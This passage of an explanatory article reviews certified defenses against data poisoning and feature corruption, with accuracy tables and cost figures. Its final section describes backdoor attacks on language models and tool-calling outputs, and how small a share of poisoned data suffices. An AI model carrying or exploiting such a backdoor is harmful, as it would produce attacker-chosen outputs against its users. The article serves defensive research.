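The other repair divides only the labels. Each submodel sees its ten columns for all 1,000 rows but has labels for just 100 of them. It trains by semi-supervised learning, which also looks for patterns in the unlabeled rows. This recovers the discarded readings, but each submodel still has only a tenth of the labels, and the semi-supervised training must be deterministic. Hammoudeh and Lowd leave open which repair would yield larger certificates.

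To work as intended, both repairs need rows to be assigned to submodels by their position in the table. The appendix instead assigns each row by a fixed function of its features and label, as DPA does. An attacker who falsifies one sensor's column could then move every row to a different submodel, and a single flipped label could affect two submodels, the one that loses the row and the one that gains it. Assigning rows by position avoids both problems because the attacker in this setting cannot insert or delete rows.

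## What the experiments certified and what it cost

Hammoudeh and Lowd certified about half of their regression model's predictions of house prices in Ames, Iowa, against changes to 1% of the training data. An unprotected model trained on all the data was accurate for 90% of the houses. They gave up some accuracy for certificates in every experiment, but how much they gave up varied a good deal between datasets.

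### Datasets and error bounds

Two of the six datasets in the regression paper contain house prices, from Ames (2,600 training examples) and Austin (12,000). The others contain 48,000 diamond prices, 308,000 temperature readings, 2,600 life expectancy figures and 4,100 emails labeled as spam or legitimate. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 15% of the true price, 3°C of the true temperature or 3 years of the true life expectancy, or if it gave an email the right label. The ensembles used either ridge regression, a kind of linear model, or boosted decision trees, whichever did better on held-out data.

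Hammoudeh and Lowd centered the bounds on the true value, so they could certify only accurate predictions. When the true value is unknown, as with a house that has not yet sold, a user would have to center the bounds on something known, such as the model's prediction.

The table gives certified accuracy, in percent, for the largest ensembles Hammoudeh and Lowd tried on Ames and Weather, the temperature dataset. PCR trains its submodels on separate blocks of data. W-OCR's submodels share blocks, and they count for more in the certificate if they withstand the deletion of any one training point. kNN-CR uses nearest neighbors. A single model with no certificate was accurate for 90.4% of Ames houses and 85.9% of Weather readings.

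| Dataset | Changes | Share of training set | PCR | W-OCR (deletions only) | kNN-CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 1 | 0.04% | 63.1 | 66.0 | 54.3 |
| Ames | 20 | 0.8% | 51.8 | 57.9 | 51.2 |
| Ames | 40 | 1.5% | 37.1 | 45.3 | 48.5 |
| Ames | 80 | 3.0% | 0.2 | 10.9 | 40.1 |
| Weather | 1 | under 0.001% | 86.7 | 84.6 | 23.8 |
| Weather | 600 | 0.2% | 67.7 | 71.5 | 22.9 |
| Weather | 1,200 | 0.4% | 25.7 | 56.2 | 21.9 |
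| Weather | 2,400 | 0.8% | 0.0 | 9.9 | 20.5 |

Each Ames submodel trained on only about ten houses, which explains most of the drop from 90.4%. With 25 blocks of about 105 houses each, PCR's certified accuracy at one change rose to 82.3%, but it could certify at most 12 changes. The Weather dataset was large enough for each submodel to train on about 100 readings, and the ensemble was as accurate as a single linear model trained on all 308,000. But even with 3,001 submodels, PCR can certify at most 1,500 changes, less than 0.5% of the training set.

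### The headline figures

According to the paper's abstract, the methods can guarantee up to 50% of predictions under 1% corruption and up to 30% under 4%. The 50% figure comes from W-OCR on Ames and Life, the life expectancy dataset. On Life, W-OCR certified 52.9% of predictions against 30 changes, slightly over 1% of the training set.

W-OCR's certificates cover only deletions, and Hammoudeh and Lowd measured them on unpoisoned training sets. If an attacker had planted 30 records, the defender would have to compute the certificates from the contaminated data, where the submodels might agree less often. PCR's certificates also cover insertions but are somewhat smaller. PCR certified 46.6% of Life predictions against 30 changes, and on Ames it was six to eight points behind W-OCR at 20 and 40 changes. kNN-CR also certified about half the Ames predictions at 1%, against both insertions and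 deletions.

The 50% figure does not hold for the larger regression datasets. On Austin, W-OCR certified 18.9% of predictions and PCR 13.1% against 120 changes, exactly 1% of the training set. On Diamonds, W-OCR certified 17.9% and PCR none against 450 changes, just under 1%. Both methods did better on the emails, where W-OCR certified 72.1% and PCR 65.1% against 45 changes.

Weighting submodels by how hard they are to corrupt helped some types of model more than others. With 151 ridge regressions on Diamonds, PCR could certify nothing beyond 75 changes, while its weighted version, W-PCR, still certified 54.5% of predictions against 105 deletions. On Austin, which used boosted trees, W-PCR and PCR had identical results at every reported size. The weighting helps little if one deletion might change many of the submodels, because an attacker would target those first.

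The figure of 30% at 4% comes from kNN-CR on Ames and covers both insertions and deletions. The large neighborhoods that make such certificates possible also make kNN-CR inaccurate, because the median price of 1,300 houses is close to the median for the whole dataset, whichever house the user asks about. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's 2023 paper on corrupted features, always guessing the median was close enough for 31.4% of Ames houses (within 15%) and 21.9% of Weather readings (within 3°C).

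Poisoning the training data cannot change a constant guess, so certifying 30% of predictions at 4% corruption is no better than making one. kNN-CR is more useful on Ames against smaller attacks, where it certified 40.1% of predictions against 80 changes. On Weather, it was barely better than a constant guess even against a single change.

### Training and solver time

PCR is quick to train. On one processor core, the largest ensemble took 261 seconds for Ames and 66 seconds for Weather. Leave-one-out retraining raised these times to 16 minutes for Ames and almost four hours for Weather. The worst case was Austin with 51 blocks, where the time rose from under two minutes to seven hours.

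Sharing data multiplies the training time again. On Austin it took 13 times as many submodels, so W-OCR would need nearly four days on one core. The submodels can train in parallel, and the defender trains them only once for all predictions.

OCR and W-OCR also have to solve an integer program for each prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd gave the solver at most 1,200 seconds, so certifying the predicted price of a single house could take 20 minutes. The solver usually either finished almost at once or timed out, and it timed out more often for W-OCR. kNN-CR avoids both kinds of work, but it has to search the training set for each prediction.

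### Certificates for corrupted features

For feature partition aggregation (FPA), Hammoudeh and Lowd reported the median certificate over the test set, counting wrong predictions as minus infinity, so a median of 13 means at least half of all predictions were correct and certified against 13 corrupted features. They compared FPA with the improved version of randomized ablation, which covers only evasion attacks.

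| Dataset | Features | Accuracy without a defense | Ablation: median certificate | Ablation: accuracy | FPA: median certificate | FPA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 95.4% | 10 | 64.7% | 13 | 62.4% |
| MNIST | 784 | 99.6% | 10 | 93.1% | 12 | 87.2% |
| Weather | 128 | 92.6% | 1 | 75.2% | 4 | 76.1% |
| Ames | 352 | 88.1% | 1 | 67.2% | 3 | 65.5% |

FPA had the larger median on all four datasets, even though its certificates also cover corrupted training data. With fewer submodels, it could match ablation's median and be more accurate. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy at a median of 10 was 75.0%, about ten points above ablation's. Its lead on MNIST depends on the run-off election; with simple voting, its median was 9, one less than ablation's.

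On Weather and Ames, FPA used boosted trees while ablation had to use linear models, so the comparison reflects the type of model as well as the defense. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore also tested FPA with linear submodels. Its best median fell from 4 to 3 on Weather and from 3 to 2 on Ames, still above ablation's 1. On Ames, linear FPA was 66.6% accurate at a median of 2, slightly below ablation's 67.2%, but with only five submodels it matched ablation's median and was 82.1% accurate. So most of FPA's advantage on tabular data remains without the trees.

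As with nearest neighbors, FPA's largest certificates are of little use. Against seven corrupted features on Ames, the best version of FPA certified 32.4% of predictions, one percentage point more than the constant guess.

FPA needs far fewer model evaluations than ablation to certify a prediction. On a desktop computer with one graphics card, FPA was 235 times faster on MNIST and more than 3,000 times faster on Weather. On CIFAR-10 it took 7 milliseconds instead of 5.4 seconds.

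On CIFAR-10, FPA's slower training partly offsets its faster predictions. Its 115 submodels took 17 hours to train, compared with under two hours for ablation's one model. FPA saves 5.4 seconds per prediction, so it would make up the difference after about 10,500 predictions, roughly the size of the CIFAR-10 test set. On tabular data, FPA also trained faster. It took under five minutes on Weather, compared with almost an hour and a half for ablation, and about a second on Ames, compared with about a minute.

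### Patches and pixels

A patch attack changes a compact area of an image, as a sticker on a road sign would. Any defense that tolerates 24 corrupted pixels also tolerates a 24-pixel patch, so Hammoudeh and Lowd compared FPA with three defenses built for patches. Derandomized smoothing takes a vote among partial views of the image, patch IBP propagates bounds through the network, and BagCert is designed to be less sensitive to the patch's shape. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent. The first two columns show the worst and best results among the eight 24-pixel rectangles.

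| Defense | 24 pixels, worst shape | 24 pixels, best shape | 5 × 5 square |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPA with run-off | 41.6 | 41.6 | 41.0 |
| Randomized ablation | 37.3 | 37.3 | 36.4 |
| Derandomized smoothing | 0.0 | 72.7 | 57.7 |
| BagCert | 43.1 | 60.2 | 60.0 |
| Patch IBP | not given | not given | 30.3 |

BagCert was better than FPA for every shape, though by only 1.5 points for its worst shape, a line one pixel wide. Derandomized smoothing was far better on squares but certified nothing for some rectangles. A defender who expects a single patch on the test image should therefore use a dedicated patch defense. FPA's certificate also covers scattered pixels, several patches at once and corrupted training images.

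Hammoudeh and Lowd also describe 41% of FPA's predictions on CIFAR-10 as robust to 1.25 million arbitrarily changed pixels. This number comes from a certificate of r = 25, which covers an attacker who chooses 25 positions in the image grid and changes the pixels there in all 50,000 training images (25 × 50,000 = 1.25 million). With twice as many training images, the same certificate would cover 2.5 million pixels. But the guarantee no longer applies if an attacker changes one pixel in each of 26 images, at 26 different positions.

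Hammoudeh and Lowd contrast the 1.25 million with the guarantee of RAB, which they call the only other certified defense against evasion, poisoning and backdoor attacks together. RAB limits the attacker's total ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of all squared changes, to at most 3 across the training data and the test input. If color values run from 0 to 1, an attacker within that limit can change all three values of three pixels from one extreme to the other. The gap is smaller between the smallest attacks outside each guarantee, which fully change 26 pixels for FPA and four for RAB.

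The two guarantees also protect against different attacks. Very faint noise across whole images can stay within RAB's limit, but it changes every pixel, so FPA's certificate doesn't cover it.

### Later certificates

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, extend the noise-based approach of RAB to many more kinds of attack. The defender repeatedly draws a random sample of the training set, adds noise to its features and labels and to the test input, trains a model, and records its prediction. The defender then calculates a limit τ on how far an attacker could shift the distribution of these noisy datasets. If θ holds the observed vote shares, the worst case is the solution to

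$$\min_{\zeta}\; \zeta_a - \zeta_b \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_f(\zeta \,\|\, \theta) \le \tau$$

where $\zeta_a$ and $\zeta_b$ are the shares of the leading label and the runner-up after an attack, and $D_f$ measures how much two distributions differ. The certificate holds if the leading label stays ahead even then.

These certificates are not directly comparable with either of Hammoudeh and Lowd's. They assume an attacker who can replace training examples but cannot insert or delete any, whereas R covers both insertions and deletions. They also limit feature changes separately for each example, so the attacker could alter different features in different examples. FPA requires the corrupted features to be the same in every example, but it does not limit the size of the changes or the number of examples affected.

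Other researchers certify one ordinary model, which can learn from all the data. Rose and Oprea cite work by Sosnin and colleagues that does this for gradient-based training by computing bounds on every model an attacker could produce. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents certificates for standard training that are both sound and complete, so they neither overstate nor understate the robustness. PCR's unit-cost assumption, by contrast, usually leaves some robustness uncertified.

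*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) computes lower bounds on the robustness of linear classifiers in under four minutes per test point. On a census dataset, the median bound was 0, but 5% of the test points had bounds above 500, so the median alone can obscure a minority of predictions that are very hard to attack.

When a spam filter keeps retraining, spammers can watch how it responds and adjust, but R applies to one fixed training set. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) bounds the worst damage from an attacker who adapts during learning, though its worked cases cover only estimating averages and linear classifiers. It bounds overall damage, so its guarantee is closer to that of Steinhardt and colleagues than to a certificate for one message.

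CoVerD determines exactly whether a network withstands sparse attacks that change a given number of pixels in a test image. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (2025) speeds it up by 1.24 to 7.07 times on its hardest benchmarks. Like FPA's guarantee, CoVerD's is deterministic, but it does not cover poisoned training data.

### Language models

The later method most similar to PCR is for language models and comes from Ghitu and Wicker's *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026). It divides the training examples among submodels, as DPA does, and has them vote on each token (a word or piece of a word). Its certificate counts inserted and deleted examples, so it is directly comparable with R.

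A certificate can guarantee that the output stays unchanged, or only that it doesn't become a particular harmful output. Suppose seven submodels vote on the next word of a payment instruction, with four votes for "send", three for "transfer" and none for "cancel". One changed training example could flip a vote and make "transfer" win, so the ordinary certificate is 0. Making "cancel" win would take three flipped votes, two from "send" and one from "transfer", so the prediction is certified against "cancel" for up to two changes.

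Ghitu and Wicker used certificates of this second kind to rule out chosen harmful outputs when a model calls software tools, even if an attacker had modified up to 0.5% of the dataset. In tests with actual backdoor attacks, voting cut their success rate from 40–48% to below 6%.

Successful attacks can corrupt much less than 0.5% of the training data. Ghitu and Wicker cite a 2021 study by Carlini and Terzis in which corrupting 0.01% of the data was enough to insert a backdoor, and a 2024 study by Shan and colleagues in which fewer than 100 poisoned samples degraded a model's outputs. In a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, 0.01% is one example, which a certificate can easily cover, but in a pretraining corpus of a billion documents it is 100,000 documents.

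Under the unit-cost assumption, a certificate against 100 changes needs at least 200 submodels that all agree, and one against 100,000 changes needs at least 200,000. According to Ghitu and Wicker, dividing the data adds little to the total training computation because each submodel trains only on its own part. Running the trained submodels adds much more, because every submodel has to process every token. Ghitu and Wicker reduced the delay by fine-tuning only part of the model, but this weakened the guarantees.

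In pretraining, each of 200 submodels would also be trained on only 0.5% of the corpus, and could end up as short of data as the Ames submodels with their ten houses. Leave-one-out retraining would get more from each submodel but requires an extra training run for every document. Even for image classifiers, Hammoudeh and Lowd noted in 2023 that the compute needed for training had prevented tests of certified poisoning defenses on the full ImageNet collection of more than a million photographs.
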